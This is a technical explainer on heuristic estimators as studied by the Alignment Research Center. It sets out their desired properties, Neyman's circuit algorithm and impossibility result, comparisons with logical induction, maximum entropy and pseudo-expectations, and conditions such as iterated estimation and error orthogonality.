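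- Respect for proofs: for every proof that X ≥ 0, there is an argument π such that G(X | Π) ≥ 0 whenever Π contains π.
- Independence of irrelevant arguments: adding π to Π leaves G(X | Π) unchanged if π is irrelevant to X.
- Invariance to repetition and order: G(X | Π) stays the same if someone repeats or rearranges the arguments in Π.
- Presumption of independence: G(XY | Π) = G(X | Π)G(Y | Π) if nothing in Π gives a reason to think that X and Y are related.

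Four of these properties are exact conditions, although respect for proofs depends on the choice of proof system. Independence of irrelevant arguments and the presumption of independence are informal, because nobody has defined "irrelevant" or "a reason to think that X and Y are related".

### What each property prevents

The condition on constants rules out an estimator that returns 0 for everything, which would satisfy the other five conditions. It applies only to numbers written out explicitly. Christiano and colleagues noted in 2024 that G(2 | Π) must be 2 but G(2 × 2 | Π) need not be 4, because an estimator isn't expected to do calculations that aren't in the arguments it is given.

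Linearity keeps the estimates for different quantities consistent. Without it, an estimator could assign a probability of 60% to both a statement and its negation.

Without respect for proofs, a later heuristic argument could overturn a proof. Combined with linearity, respect for proofs also covers equalities. If X and Y are provably equal, then X − Y and Y − X are both provably at least 0, so the estimates for X and Y must be equal. For this reason, the Alignment Research Center's *Research update* describes a heuristic estimator as a generalized proof verifier.

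An estimate should not change when the estimator receives an irrelevant argument or a repeated one. Otherwise, someone could change the estimated number of twin primes by adding facts about triangles. In the square-root example, a proof that one digit is 5 raises the estimate from 90 to 90.5, and an estimator that added 0.5 every time it received that proof would reach 95 after ten copies. Writing the arguments as a set Π rules out effects of repetition and order in the mathematical definition, but a program reads its arguments in some order, so its designer has to make sure that the order has no effect.

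An estimator needs the presumption of independence because the other properties often allow a wide range of estimates. If A and B are unrelated bits, each with an estimate of ½, then linearity and the provable bounds allow any estimate from 0 to ½ for the product AB, while presuming independence gives ½ × ½ = ¼.

### Testing the midpoint estimator

The midpoint estimator, which returns the middle of the tightest proven bounds, does well on several of these conditions. Reordering the proofs or repeating one doesn't change the tightest bounds. If X is bounded, a proof that X ≥ 0 keeps the midpoint at 0 or above.

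The midpoint estimator fails the presumption of independence, since it estimates AB as ½. It also gives ½ to A(1 − B), (1 − A)B and (1 − A)(1 − B). These four products correspond to the four possible combinations of A and B, so exactly one of them equals 1. Their sum is provably 1, and the estimator returns 1 for the sum once it is given that proof. But the four separate estimates add up to 2, which violates linearity. An estimator can therefore respect every proof and still give incoherent probabilities.

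### Why an argument can make an estimate worse

Christiano and colleagues deliberately left out the attractive property that every additional argument moves the estimate closer to the truth, or at least no further from it. They don't expect even an ideal estimator to have this property.

Suppose A, B and C each equal +1 or −1, and the estimate for each is 0. The estimate for A + B + C is then also 0. A proof that A = 1 raises this estimate to 1. If B and C are both −1, the true sum is −1, so the proof has increased the error from 1 to 2.

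No other response to the proof would avoid this. The true sum could still be 1 or −1, and the original estimate of 0 is off by 1 in both cases. Only 0 is within 1 of both values, so an estimator that never got worse would have to leave the estimate at 0. Linearity rules that out, because the estimate for A is now 1 while those for B and C are still 0.

The proof does help on average. If B and C were independent coin tosses, learning that A = 1 would make the estimate better three quarters of the time and worse a quarter of the time, and the average squared error would fall from 3 to 2. This assumes that whoever chose which term to reveal did so without looking at its value.

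### A test based on examples

Christiano and colleagues say that even an estimator with all six properties might not be reasonable, so they propose testing candidates on examples. Each example consists of a quantity X, a value μ, and an informal argument that X is about μ. For instance, X could be the number of twin prime pairs below 2^256, with μ about 4.9 × 10^72 and the usual density estimate, corrected for small primes, as the argument.

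A candidate passes if someone can translate the informal argument into a formal argument π such that

G(X | Π) ≈ μ for every set Π that contains π.

The condition covers sets that an adversary has filled with misleading arguments. The test does not need a definition of a spurious argument, because it uses only quantities for which a large revision would greatly surprise experts, and assumes that any argument producing such a revision is probably spurious. The sum of square-root digits would be a poor choice, because valid proofs move its estimate from 90 to 78.

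How close the estimate must stay to μ depends on the quantity. For the probability that some input to SHA-256 gives all zeros, the estimate can legitimately change by about 2^−256, but a change of 2^−128 would suggest that the estimator had accepted a bad argument.

An estimator could pass any fixed list of examples by storing the answers. Christiano and colleagues therefore want to test estimators on examples that the designer hasn't seen, and in 2022 they planned to keep a large private collection. They believed that every fully precise estimator then available would accept spurious arguments.

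The test relies on experts to judge correctly which estimates are safe. Before anyone knew the identity that relates solutions of a³ + b³ = c³, an estimated probability of 100% that a solution exists might have seemed safe. An estimator that kept this estimate whatever further arguments it was given would have passed the test, even though the estimate was wrong.

### An algorithm with two of the properties

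Christiano and colleagues suggested starting with Boolean circuits to make the problem easier. Suppose an argument shows that a circuit outputs 1 exactly when k apparently unrelated bits are all 1, and that each bit is 1 half the time. The estimated probability that the circuit outputs 1 should be 2^−k. If another argument shows that two of those bits are almost always equal, the estimate should roughly double.

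Neyman's doctoral thesis, *Algorithmic Bayesian Epistemology* (2024), gives an efficient algorithm for estimating p(C), the fraction of inputs on which a circuit C outputs 1. The algorithm satisfies linearity and respect for proofs. Linearity means that the estimate for C is the average of the estimates for the two circuits obtained by fixing one input bit at 0 and at 1. Respect for proofs means that if someone proves a linear inequality, such as p(C₁) + p(C₂) ≤ 1, the estimates obey it too.

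The restriction to linear inequalities is deliberate, because a good estimate need not satisfy every proven fact. For example, given a proof that p(C) is either below ⅓ or above ⅔, ½ is still a reasonable estimate of p(C).

The algorithm has four steps:

1. Check each argument, and keep those that are valid proofs of linear inequalities.
2. Add the equations that must hold between a circuit and the versions of it with some inputs fixed.
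3. Use linear programming, a standard way of solving systems of linear inequalities, to find a value for every circuit mentioned so far that satisfies all the inequalities and equations. The true values satisfy them, so a solution always exists.
4. Convert these values into a prediction for each individual input of the circuit in question, and average the predictions.

In step 4, the algorithm assigns a number to each combination of fixed inputs that the proofs mention. Its prediction for an input is the sum of the numbers whose combinations match that input. It chooses the numbers so that the predictions have the averages found in step 3. A circuit and its restricted versions share the same predictions, which guarantees linearity.

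### A small example

What fraction of the 16 possible assignments of true and false satisfies the formula (x₁ or x₂ or x₃) and (x₁ or x₂ or x₄)?

Neyman's approach treats the formula as one of a family, obtained by choosing whether to negate the variable in each of the six places where one appears. A single circuit can represent the whole family by taking these choices as extra inputs. On average over the family, each of the two clauses is true with probability ⅞, so both are true with probability 49/64, which is the starting estimate for the original formula.

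The variable x₁ appears without negation in both clauses, so both are true when x₁ is true. When x₁ is false, each clause is true with probability ¾, if the other variables are still negated at random. The average is ½ × (1 + 9/16) = 50/64, so knowing how x₁ appears raises the estimate by 1/64. Knowing how x₂ appears raises it by another 1/64. Knowing how x₃ and x₄ appear makes no difference, because each appears only once.

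Given proofs of these averages, the algorithm adds the corrections and returns 51/64. The correct fraction is 52/64. The estimate is 1/64 too low because x₁ and x₂ appear together in both clauses, and a further argument about the pair would correct this.

Neyman tried the method on 10,000 random formulas with ten variables and five clauses. The estimates explained 78% of the variance in the true fractions.

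Adding corrections can also produce an impossible answer. If a formula consists of the clause (x₁ or x₂ or x₃) repeated ten times, the true fraction of assignments that satisfy it is 0.875, but the same calculation gives 1.06. Supplying a proof that this formula's fraction is at most 1 would bring the estimate back into range. The proof would have to be about this particular formula, since one general proof that every fraction is at most 1 doesn't correct the estimate for every circuit.

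### Irrelevant information changes the answer

Step 3 usually has many solutions, and the algorithm returns whichever one its linear-programming method finds. Neyman calls the resulting estimates arbitrary in some sense. For example, the procedure does not guarantee an estimate of ¼ for the product of two unrelated bits.

A more principled choice would be the centroid, the average of all the solutions. If we know only that the fractions for three circuits C₁, C₂ and C₃ lie between 0 and 1, the centroid gives ½ for each.

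A fourth circuit, C, outputs 1 when C₁, C₂ and C₃ all do. Whatever those three circuits are, p(C) is at least 0, at least p(C₁) + p(C₂) + p(C₃) − 2, and at most the smallest of p(C₁), p(C₂) and p(C₃). Adding these bounds changes the estimate of p(C₁) from ½ to 14/25, even though they give no new information about C₁. The estimate rises because somewhat larger values of p(C₁), p(C₂) and p(C₃) leave a wider range of possible values for p(C), so they count for more in the average.

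This clearly violates independence of irrelevant arguments, even without a general definition of the term. The inequalities hold for any three circuits, so they can't be evidence about these three.

### What is provably impossible

Neyman proved that, unless P = PP, no polynomial-time algorithm can produce estimates that satisfy linearity, respect proofs, and meet the natural requirement that estimates of probabilities always lie between 0 and 1. If P = PP, computers could count the solutions of any logical formula in polynomial time, that is, in a number of steps bounded by a fixed power of the formula's length. Almost all complexity theorists believe that P ≠ PP, but nobody has proved it.

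The proof uses a family of formulas like the one above, with k clauses of three variables each, and the circuit that represents the whole family. Suppose an estimator has all three properties, and give it the following proofs:

- One proof shows that the circuit outputs 1 on a fraction (⅞)^k of its inputs.
- For each clause and each of the eight ways of negating its variables, a proof shows that the circuit outputs 0 whenever the variables make that clause false.

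The proofs of the second kind force certain averages to be 0. By linearity, each is an average of the estimates for individual inputs. None of those estimates can be negative, so all of them must be 0. The estimator therefore gives the correct answer for every input that makes the formula false.

For each remaining input, the correct output is 1 and the estimate is at most 1. If any of these estimates were less than 1, the overall average would be below (⅞)^k. So they all equal 1, and the estimator is correct on every input. By linearity, its estimate for any particular formula is also exact.

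For the two-clause example, 17 proofs would force the answer 52/64. For a formula with 1,000 clauses, 8,001 short proofs would force an exact count of its solutions. Counting solutions is #P-hard in general, so it is believed to be infeasible. Neyman's algorithm avoids this conclusion because its estimates for individual inputs can be below 0 or above 1, so errors in opposite directions can cancel.

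The theorem implies that, if P and PP differ, an efficient estimator for circuits with linearity and respect for proofs must sometimes give probabilities below 0 or above 1. This doesn't rule out an estimator with the original six properties, because they don't include keeping every probability between 0 and 1, and respect for proofs guarantees those limits only where someone has supplied a proof.

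### Has anyone found an estimator with all six?

In 2022 Christiano and colleagues knew of no estimator with all six properties, and none has appeared since. The estimator must also be efficient. When the quantities are fixed numbers, a program could satisfy all six conditions, including the one on products, by ignoring the heuristic arguments it was given and computing every quantity exactly. But it would be useless for the quantities that motivate the project, because computing them would take far too long or never finish.

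Neyman left open whether an estimator could also satisfy conditions modelled on conditional expectations. One such condition is iterated estimation, which requires an estimator's current estimate to equal its estimate of what it would output with more information. In their 2024 paper, Christiano and colleagues still called the estimator hypothetical and did not precisely define the two informal properties.

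Later work has produced estimators for narrower problems. *Estimating the expected output of wide random MLPs more efficiently than sampling* (2026) evaluates cumulant propagation on simple neural networks with random weights, including its estimates of small probabilities. An estimator can be accurate on such networks without having the six properties. A version of cumulant propagation that tracks only selected correlations can estimate the average of a square as negative, which violates respect for proofs.

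Nobody has proved that the six properties are incompatible for an efficient estimator. A proof either way would first require defining exactly what counts as irrelevant and what counts as a reason to think two quantities are related.

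## How does this differ from other ways of assigning probabilities to mathematical claims?

Logicians, philosophers and computer scientists assigned probabilities to mathematical claims long before ARC proposed heuristic estimators, and some of their methods have several of the six properties. The twin prime conjecture is a good test of these methods. Suppose someone argues that there are about 1.32N/ln²N twin prime pairs below N, and hence infinitely many. A heuristic estimator should then give the conjecture a probability of 1, and lower that probability only if a further argument undermines the calculation.

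### Coherent probabilities over sentences

One approach assigns a probability to every sentence of a formal language, such as the language of Peano arithmetic, the standard axioms for the whole numbers. The probabilities are coherent if every theorem has probability 1, every sentence that can be disproved has probability 0, and, for any two sentences that provably can't both be true, the probability that one of them is true is the sum of their probabilities. In *Logical Induction* (2016), Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues credit these conditions to Haim Gaifman's 1964 work.

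Coherent probabilities already reflect the result of every calculation, so doing the calculation cannot change them. For example, the estimate for the sum of the twenty square-root digits is 78, the correct total, before anyone has worked out any of the roots. Likewise, if Peano arithmetic proves the twin prime conjecture, the conjecture has probability 1 whether or not anyone has found the proof.

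Mercier, Lopez-Wild and Spiegel (2026), in *At the Edge of Putnam's Program*, prove that no algorithm can compute coherent probabilities for arithmetic. If one could, a program could go through all the sentences in order and declare each one true or false, always keeping the probability of the combined choices above zero. At least one option always does this, and the program could find it by computing both probabilities more and more precisely until one is clearly positive. The result would be a complete and consistent set of sentences that includes every theorem, and it follows from Gödel's work that no algorithm can produce such a set. At best, a procedure's outputs can converge to coherent probabilities, with no indication of how close they are at any stage.

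Gaifman also proposed that the probability of a statement of the form "some number has property F" should be the limit, as n grows, of the probability that at least one of the first n numbers has the property. Mercier and colleagues show that this rule gives every true sentence of arithmetic probability 1 and every false one probability 0. For example, the twin prime conjecture says that for every number m, there is a pair of twin primes above m. If there is a pair above a given m, a calculation proves it, so the statement that one exists has probability 1. If there is none, calculations rule out every candidate, so the limit is 0. The conjecture therefore has probability 1 if it is true and 0 if it is false.

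Marcus Hutter and colleagues kept a condition of this kind in *Probabilities on Sentences in an Expressive Logic* (2012), and Garrabrant and colleagues note that no algorithm can even approximate the resulting probabilities. Abram Demski gave up the condition the same year. The procedure Demski proposed draws sentences at random, favouring short ones, and adds each to a theory unless it contradicts the sentences already in it. A sentence's probability is its chance of ending up in the theory. If the axioms don't settle the twin prime conjecture, its probability depends on whether sentences that imply it tend to be drawn before sentences that rule it out, and the heuristic argument for the conjecture has no effect on this order.

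Other proposals, such as Gaifman's in 2004 and Paul Christiano's in 2014, weaken coherence for reasoners with limited time. For example, probabilities might have to respect an implication only after someone has proved it. Garrabrant and colleagues object that this doesn't determine what the probabilities should be when there is no proof yet, as with twin primes.

### Logical induction

Garrabrant and colleagues replaced coherence with a condition about betting. On day n, their algorithm publishes a price between $0 and $1 for every sentence. A share in a sentence is worth $1 if the sentence is true. Each day, a theorem prover also releases theorems, such as all those with proofs of at most n characters.

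A trader is a program that buys and sells shares after seeing the prices so far, and its running time on day n is at most polynomial in n. Its holdings have a value under each assignment of true and false to the sentences that fits the released theorems and obeys the rules for "and", "or" and "not". A trader exploits the market if its net worth under these assignments has a fixed lower bound but no upper bound. The prices form a logical inductor if no such trader exploits the market.

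For example, suppose the price of "1 + 1 = 2" is always 50 cents. A trader who buys one share a day gains 50 cents on each share once the prover proves the sentence, so the profit grows without limit. Traders can also profit from sentences that nobody will ever prove. Ten shares in A at 20 cents and ten in B at 30 cents cost $5. If the prover then shows that A or B is true, the shares are together worth at least $10, even if neither sentence is ever proved on its own. *Betting on what is neither verifiable nor falsifiable* (2024) points out that if shares paid out only on proof, their prices would measure provability instead of truth.

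Garrabrant and colleagues prove that a computable logical inductor exists. Each trader's orders must vary continuously with the prices, so there are always prices at which the trader neither buys nor sells. The algorithm combines the traders into one, adding more each day, and publishes prices at which the combined trader makes no trades.

The prices converge to coherent probabilities and reflect patterns before the proofs are found. If a program can quickly write down a sequence of theorems, the price of the nth theorem on day n approaches $1, however long the proofs are. Otherwise, a trader could keep buying underpriced theorems and wait for the proofs. If the sentences in a sequence are true with frequency p, and no trader can detect any further pattern, the price approaches p. For example, if late digits of π are as unpredictable as they seem, the price of "the nth digit is 7" approaches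 10 cents.

A logical inductor could learn to rely on heuristic arguments. Suppose the nth sentence is the claim that the number of twin primes between 10^n and 10^(n+1) is within 1% of the corrected estimate. If these sentences are all true from some point on, the inductor's prices for them must approach $1 long before anyone could count the primes. Garrabrant and colleagues compare this to the mathematician G. H. Hardy learning to trust Srinivasa Ramanujan's unproved formulas after verifying enough of them.

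A logical inductor takes in only theorems, so the heuristic argument for the twin prime conjecture doesn't change its prices when the argument first appears. Christiano and colleagues contrast this with the estimator they want, which should accept the argument because of what it says. Trust based on a record of successes is inductive and can take a very long time to develop, since no algorithm can compute a bound on how long the prices take to settle. Garrabrant and colleagues prove that the limiting price of any sentence stays below $1 unless the axioms prove it, so even a perfect record wouldn't be enough to bring the conjecture's price to $1.

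### Maximum entropy

The entropy of a probability distribution is the sum of −p ln p over its possible outcomes. It is zero if one outcome is certain and largest if all are equally likely. The principle of maximum entropy is to choose the distribution with the highest entropy among those that fit the known facts. According to *From Statistical Knowledge Bases to Degrees of Belief*, this distribution is chosen because it adds the least information to those facts.

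If we know only the probabilities of separate events, the principle gives independence. Let A and B have probabilities a and b, and let t be the unknown probability that both occur. The four possible combinations have probabilities t, a − t, b − t and 1 − a − b + t. Setting the derivative of the entropy to zero gives

t(1 − a − b + t) = (a − t)(b − t)

and multiplying this out leaves t = ab.

The principle of maximum entropy also gives an answer when we have partial information about how events are related. Suppose three events each have a probability of 10%, and each pair occurs together with a probability of 5%. The probability of all three occurring together could be anything from 0 to 5%, and maximum entropy gives about 3.7%.

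For twin primes, the density of the primes alone gives the Cramér estimate. If we also know how the primality of n, and separately that of n + 2, depends on the remainder when n is divided by 6, maximum entropy makes the two independent given that remainder. This multiplies the estimate by 1.5, as in the earlier calculation. *Credal Networks under Maximum Entropy* (2013) describes how to use the known facts to construct a graph that shows such conditional independencies.

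This makes maximum entropy the best existing candidate for a heuristic estimator. Let Π be a set of proofs, and let G(Y | Π) be the average of Y under the maximum entropy distribution consistent with the facts they prove. If the number of possibilities is finite, this estimator satisfies linearity and respect for proofs, and it presumes independence when none of those facts connects X and Y.

However, maximizing entropy is not efficient. The entropy of a distribution over n yes-or-no statements is a sum over 2^n combinations, which for 300 statements is more than the number of atoms in the observable universe. Shortcuts exist for some kinds of facts, such as a partly known covariance matrix, and *A Polynomial-time Fragment of Epistemic Probabilistic Argumentation (Technical Report)* (2018) describes another case. But if the facts include the definition of every gate in a circuit, maximum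 entropy makes all inputs equally likely. The estimate is then the exact fraction of inputs for which the circuit outputs 1, which is #P-hard to compute.

The estimator also responds to irrelevant arguments. If we know nothing about a statement A, its probability is ½. Suppose we notice that another statement C implies A. This rules out one of the four combinations of truth values, the one where C is true and A is false. The other three are equally likely, so the probability of A rises to ⅔.

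The conjecture that n, n + 2 and n + 6 are all prime for infinitely many n implies the twin prime conjecture, and so do similar conjectures with 8, 12 or 14 in place of 6. Listing ten of them raises the probability of the twin prime conjecture to 1,024/1,025, or 99.9%, although nobody has learned anything about primes.

In other cases, the principle of maximum entropy gives no answer, or more than one. If we know only the mean of a real number, we can always increase the entropy by spreading its distribution more widely, so there is no maximum. If we know only that the side of a square is between 0 and 1, maximum entropy makes all lengths equally likely, so the average area is ⅓. If we apply it to the area instead, the average area is ½.

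### Pseudo-expectations

In the blog post *A different type of pseudo* (Windows on Theory, 2015), the computer scientist Boaz Barak suggests modelling the beliefs of an observer with limited computing power. He considers a logical formula with exactly one solution. An observer who can't find the solution might reasonably say that its seventh variable is true with probability 60%. But the observer can easily see that the solution satisfies every clause of the formula, and the only probability distribution with that property puts all its weight on the one solution. To allow the 60%, Barak lets some of the weights be negative.

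The resulting estimates, called pseudo-expectations of degree d, assign a number to every polynomial of degree up to d in the unknowns. They are linear, assign 1 to the constant 1, and assign at least 0 to any square of degree up to d. These conditions match the sum-of-squares proof system, which derives inequalities from the fact that squares are never negative. The estimates therefore satisfy every inequality that the system can prove using degree up to d.

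Suppose x, y and z each equal +1 or −1. A pseudo-expectation of degree 2 can estimate each of xy, yz and xz as −½, which implies that each pair differs 75% of the time. This is impossible because at least two of the three must always be equal, so the pairs can differ at most two thirds of the time on average. A pseudo-expectation of degree 4 can't produce these estimates, because it must assign a nonnegative value to the square of 1 + xy + yz + xz. That square simplifies to 4(1 + xy + yz + xz), which would equal −2 under these estimates.

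For a fixed degree, a standard optimisation method can efficiently find a pseudo-expectation, which satisfies linearity and a form of respect for proofs. But this approach doesn't provide a default guess. For the product AB of the two unrelated bits from earlier, it allows any value from 0 to ½. Raising the degree doesn't rule out any of these values, because each is the expectation of AB under an actual probability distribution. The twin prime argument isn't a sum-of-squares proof, so it doesn't narrow the range of estimates for twin primes either.

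*Bayesianism, frequentism, and the planted clique* (Barak, 2016) added a starting point for assigning probabilities. An observer is given a network of n points and told that it contains a hidden clique, a group of k points that are all linked to one another. The observer begins with the maximum entropy assumption that every group of k points is equally likely to be the clique, so each point belongs to it with probability k/n. The observer then adjusts this estimate using simple features of the network.

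A randomly chosen point in a network of 10,000 points has a 0.9% probability of being in a clique of 91. If every pair of points not both in the clique is linked with probability ½, a typical point outside the clique has about 5,000 links, and one inside has about 45 more. If the chosen point has 5,100 links, Bayes' theorem raises its probability of being in the clique to about 3.6%.

Combining many such features this way quickly becomes unmanageable. Barak and five co-authors instead required the estimates to be simple functions of the network and to be calibrated, meaning they match the truth on average over networks drawn from the starting distribution. Most of their work was proving that the resulting estimates of squares are never negative.

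Barak also describes random models of the primes in terms of a bounded observer, who allows for small factors, treats the primes as otherwise random, and so would accept the corrected twin prime estimate. But there is only one set of primes, so calibration has no meaning here until someone chooses a family of similar problems to average over. Barak's example also has no rule for deciding which facts the observer should work out, and Barak says that a fuller theory has yet to be discovered.

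### Learning instead of formalising

Logical induction arguably makes a separate theory of heuristic arguments unnecessary. If presuming independence works, a logical inductor will eventually assign probabilities that way, and if a better rule exists, it will learn that too. A neural network trained to predict whether mathematical statements are true might do the same in practice.

Christiano and colleagues accept that such a network might become a good heuristic estimator, but they want to understand what it would have learned, which they say a description of the learning process doesn't explain. In their view, people are already in the position of a logical inductor, having noticed that a certain kind of argument tends to predict well but being unable to say exactly what makes an argument valid.

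A learned predictor also requires past outcomes to train on, and failures as rare as ARC's one-in-10^18 example would almost certainly never occur in testing. The predictor could still estimate their probability accurately by generalising from more common events, but nobody could check those estimates against observed failures.

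## Can an estimator be unable to predict its own errors?

Neyman's circuit algorithm satisfies linearity and respect for proofs, yet its estimates are partly arbitrary. In 2024 Christiano and colleagues looked for a further property that would rule out such estimators. They began with the informal principle of unpredictable errors, under which a heuristic estimator should not be able to predict its own errors.

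The idea comes from Bayesian reasoning, in which a person revises probabilities as evidence arrives. Suppose a machine picks a number p at random between 0 and 1, makes a coin that lands heads with probability p, and tosses it. Someone who knows only this procedure gives heads a probability of ½. If they then learn p, they will change their probability to p, which could be 0.9 or 0.2. The possible values of p average ½, so before learning p they expect no change on average. If they expected a rise or a fall, they would already have a reason to change their probability. Probability theorists call this absence of expected change the martingale property.

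### Iterated estimation

The law of iterated expectations states this for ordinary probabilities. If H′ is some information and H is the same information plus more, then

E[E[Y | H] | H′] = E[Y | H′]

For example, someone who learns that a die has landed on an even number expects 4, and someone who learns that the number is odd expects 3. The average of these two expectations is 3.5, which is the expectation before learning either.

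Iterated estimation is the same equation with a heuristic estimator in place of the expectation:

G(G(Y | Π) | Π′) = G(Y | Π′) whenever Π′ is contained in Π

The inner estimate uses the larger set of arguments, and the outer one is a guess at that estimate from the smaller set. It makes sense to ask an estimator for this guess because G is a program that produces a number when run on a fixed Y and Π. G(Y | Π) is therefore a formally defined quantity like any other.

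In the square-root example, the estimate of the sum starts at 90. The proof π₁₀₁ of the first digit will change it to 85.5 plus that digit, which gives ten possible values from 85.5 to 94.5. These average 90, so G(G(Y | π₁₀₁) | ∅) should be 90. Once π₁₀₁ has raised the estimate to 90.5, G(G(Y | π₁₀₁, π₁₀₂) | π₁₀₁) should be 90.5 too, even though π₁₀₂ will lower the estimate to 90.

Neyman notes a reason to doubt this. The expression G(Y | π₁₀₁, π₁₀₂) contains all of the proof π₁₀₂, so an estimator could use that proof to output 90, but iterated estimation requires it to ignore that proof. Neyman replies that an estimator should ignore it, because an estimator should use only the arguments it is given.

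Iterated estimation and linearity together imply that G(Y − G(Y | Π) | Π′) = 0, so the estimator always estimates its own error as zero.

### Error orthogonality

An estimator can satisfy iterated estimation while ignoring relevant arguments. Suppose an estimator accepts π₁₀₁ when asked about the digit but returns 90 for the sum Y whatever arguments it receives. It correctly predicts that its future estimate of Y will be 90, but a high digit would suggest that 90 is too low. Linearity excludes this estimator because Y is a sum, but it is less helpful for products.

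Error orthogonality addresses such cases by bringing in a second quantity, X:

G((Y − G(Y | Π)) × G(X | Π₁) | Π₂) = 0 whenever Π₁ and Π₂ are both contained in Π

The first factor is the error in the estimate of Y, and the second is an estimate of X based on some or all of the same arguments. If the estimate of their product were nonzero, adding some multiple of G(X | Π₁) to G(Y | Π) should give a better estimate of Y.

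The corresponding fact about ordinary probabilities is what Christiano and colleagues call the projection law:

E[(Y − E[Y | H]) × E[X | H] | H′] = 0

The name comes from geometry. We can treat random quantities as vectors and call two of them orthogonal when their product has expectation zero. E[Y | H] is then the projection of Y onto the quantities that H determines, and the error, Y − E[Y | H], is orthogonal to all of them.

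A heuristic estimator deals with fixed numbers, so any correlation between them is subjective. ARC's *A Mike's-Eye View of ARC's Research* (2026) gives the example of an observer with limited computing power, who might see no correlation between an election result and whether the trillionth digit of π is even.

In the digits example, let X be the sixth digit of √101. The outer estimate depends on which calculations use π₁₀₁:

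| Arguments for Y (Π) | Arguments for X (Π₁) | Arguments for the outer estimate (Π₂) | Outer estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| π₁₀₁ | π₁₀₁ | π₁₀₁ | 0 |
| π₁₀₁ | π₁₀₁ | none | 0 |
| none | none | π₁₀₁ | 2.25 |
| none | π₁₀₁ | none | 8.25 |

When all three estimates use the proof, the estimate of X is 5 and the estimates of Y and G(Y | Π) are both 90.5. The estimated error is therefore 0, and so is the product.

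If only the outer estimate lacks the proof, the digit is unknown. But the estimate of Y will already include the digit, whatever it is, so any error must come from the other nineteen digits, which are unconnected to this one.

If only the outer estimate has the proof, Π₂ is not contained in Π, and the condition fails. The outer estimate of Y is 90.5, while G(Y | ∅) is 90 and G(X | ∅) is 4.5, so the result is (90.5 − 90) × 4.5 = 2.25. Someone with more information can often see an error in an estimate made with less, so this is not a fault in the estimator.

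The condition also fails if only the estimate of X uses the proof. If the digit is d, the estimate of X is d, and the sum differs from 90 by d − 4.5 on average. Christiano and colleagues say only that the outer estimate should then be positive. Averaging d × (d − 4.5) over the ten digits gives 8.25.

Setting X = 1 turns error orthogonality into iterated estimation only if the estimator treats the program G(1 | Π₁) as the number 1 when it appears inside a product. Neither linearity nor the condition on constants guarantees this, so Christiano and colleagues don't regard error orthogonality as a strict generalisation of iterated estimation.

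### Pulling out known factors

Neyman had earlier proposed a related property. In probability theory, if the information H determines X, then E[XY | H] = X × E[Y | H], because X is then just a constant. The version for estimators is

G(G(X | Π′) × Y | Π) = G(X | Π′) × G(Y | Π) whenever Π′ is contained in Π

If π₁₀₁ gives an estimate of 5 for X, an estimator that has both π₁₀₁ and π₁₀₂ should estimate the product as 5 × 90 = 450.

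Combined with linearity and iterated estimation, this property implies error orthogonality whenever Π₁ is contained in Π₂. In that case, G(X | Π₁) can be factored out of the outer estimate as a constant, and it multiplies an estimated error of zero. This covers the first row of the table but not the second, where the factor is not a constant under the outer estimate.

### Meeting the conditions by fiat

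Christiano and colleagues raise two objections to iterated estimation and error orthogonality. One is that an estimator might satisfy them only because of a rule added for that purpose. For example, a programmer could add a rule that checks whether the quantity to be estimated has the form G(Y | Π), where Π contains the available arguments Π′, and if so returns G(Y | Π′). The estimator would then satisfy the equation for iterated estimation without estimating digits, primes or circuits any better.

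They want the property to follow from the estimator's general behaviour, and compare this with a proof verifier. For any proposed proof of x, the statement "if the verifier accepts this proof of x, then x is true" has a proof of its own. This new proof uses either the original proof of x, if the verifier accepts it, or a record of the verifier's computation showing that it rejects. A good verifier accepts the new proof by checking it in the usual way, without a special rule for statements about itself.

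Christiano and colleagues don't know whether the special rule is compatible with linearity and respect for proofs. The special rule could conflict with respect for proofs, for example, if Π′ included a proof that the better-informed estimate G(Y | Π) is at least 95. Respect for proofs would require a guess of at least 95 for that estimate, but the special rule would still give the present estimate of Y, which might be 90.

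Logical inductors show that a similar property can arise without a special rule. Garrabrant and colleagues prove that an inductor's current expectation of a quantity approaches its expectation of what it will believe on a chosen later day. If today's price for a share stayed well below the market's own forecast of the later price, a trader could profit by buying the share, selling the forecast, and later selling the share to cover the forecast's payout. *A Formal Approach to the Problem of Logical Non-Omniscience* (Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues, 2017) lists self-trust as one of ten desirable properties that follow from computability and resistance to exploitation. But the equality between current and expected later beliefs holds only in the limit, whereas iterated estimation applies to every set of arguments.

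### Saying nothing about simple quantities

The other objection is that these properties don't help much in finding an estimator. Linearity applies directly to simple quantities, such as the sum of two digits, but every instance of iterated estimation or error orthogonality requires G to estimate a quantity that contains G's own code. Someone who hasn't yet designed G can't learn much from a constraint on how it handles that code.

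The properties also permit estimates that are consistently wrong. An estimator that guessed 7 for every unknown digit would start at 140. It could satisfy iterated estimation by predicting that each new proof would leave the total unchanged on average. But if digits are equally common, each proof would lower the total by an average of 2.5. Anyone who kept a record of the errors would notice this pattern, even though the estimator could not predict it.

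### Accuracy over a distribution of problems

Christiano and colleagues therefore tried replacing the outer estimate with an actual average. Choose a probability distribution over problems Y, and a predictor X, which is a number one can calculate for each problem. An estimator f is X-accurate if

E[(Y − f(Y)) × X] = 0

where the average is over the chosen distribution. If X is always 1, this means that f has the right mean, which the estimator that guesses 7 for each digit does not. An estimator is self-accurate if the equation holds with X = f(Y), and multiaccurate for a set of predictors if it holds for each of them. The term "multiaccuracy" comes from research on algorithmic fairness, where it describes a predictor that looks unbiased to a given set of statistical tests.

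Their example is Y = 2c₁ + 3c₂, where c₁ and c₂ are independent and normally distributed with mean 0 and variance 1. Consider the estimator 3c₂, whose error is 2c₁:

- The average of 2c₁ is 0, so the estimator has the right mean.
- The average of 2c₁ × 3c₂ is 0, so it is self-accurate.
- The average of 2c₁ × c₁ is 2, so it isn't c₁-accurate.

The same calculation for some other estimators gives:

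| Estimator | Right mean | c₁-accurate | Self-accurate | Mean squared error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3c₂ | yes | no | yes | 4 |
| 2c₁ | yes | yes | yes | 9 |
| 2c₁ + 1 | no | yes | no | 10 |
| 2c₁ + c₂ | yes | yes | no | 4 |
| 2c₁ + 3c₂ | yes | yes | yes | 0 |

Accuracy doesn't imply a small error. The estimator 2c₁ has all three properties, but its mean squared error is more than twice that of 3c₂. What accuracy does guarantee is that the estimator has already made full linear use of the predictor. To see why, add a multiple k of X to the estimate and expand the mean squared error:

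E[(Y − f − kX)²] = E[(Y − f)²] − 2k × E[(Y − f)X] + k² × E[X²]

If f is X-accurate, the middle term is zero, and since the last term is never negative, no choice of k reduces the error. If f isn't X-accurate, the best choice is k = E[(Y − f)X] / E[X²]. For the estimate 3c₂ and the predictor c₁, this gives k = 2, and adding 2c₁ makes the estimate exact.

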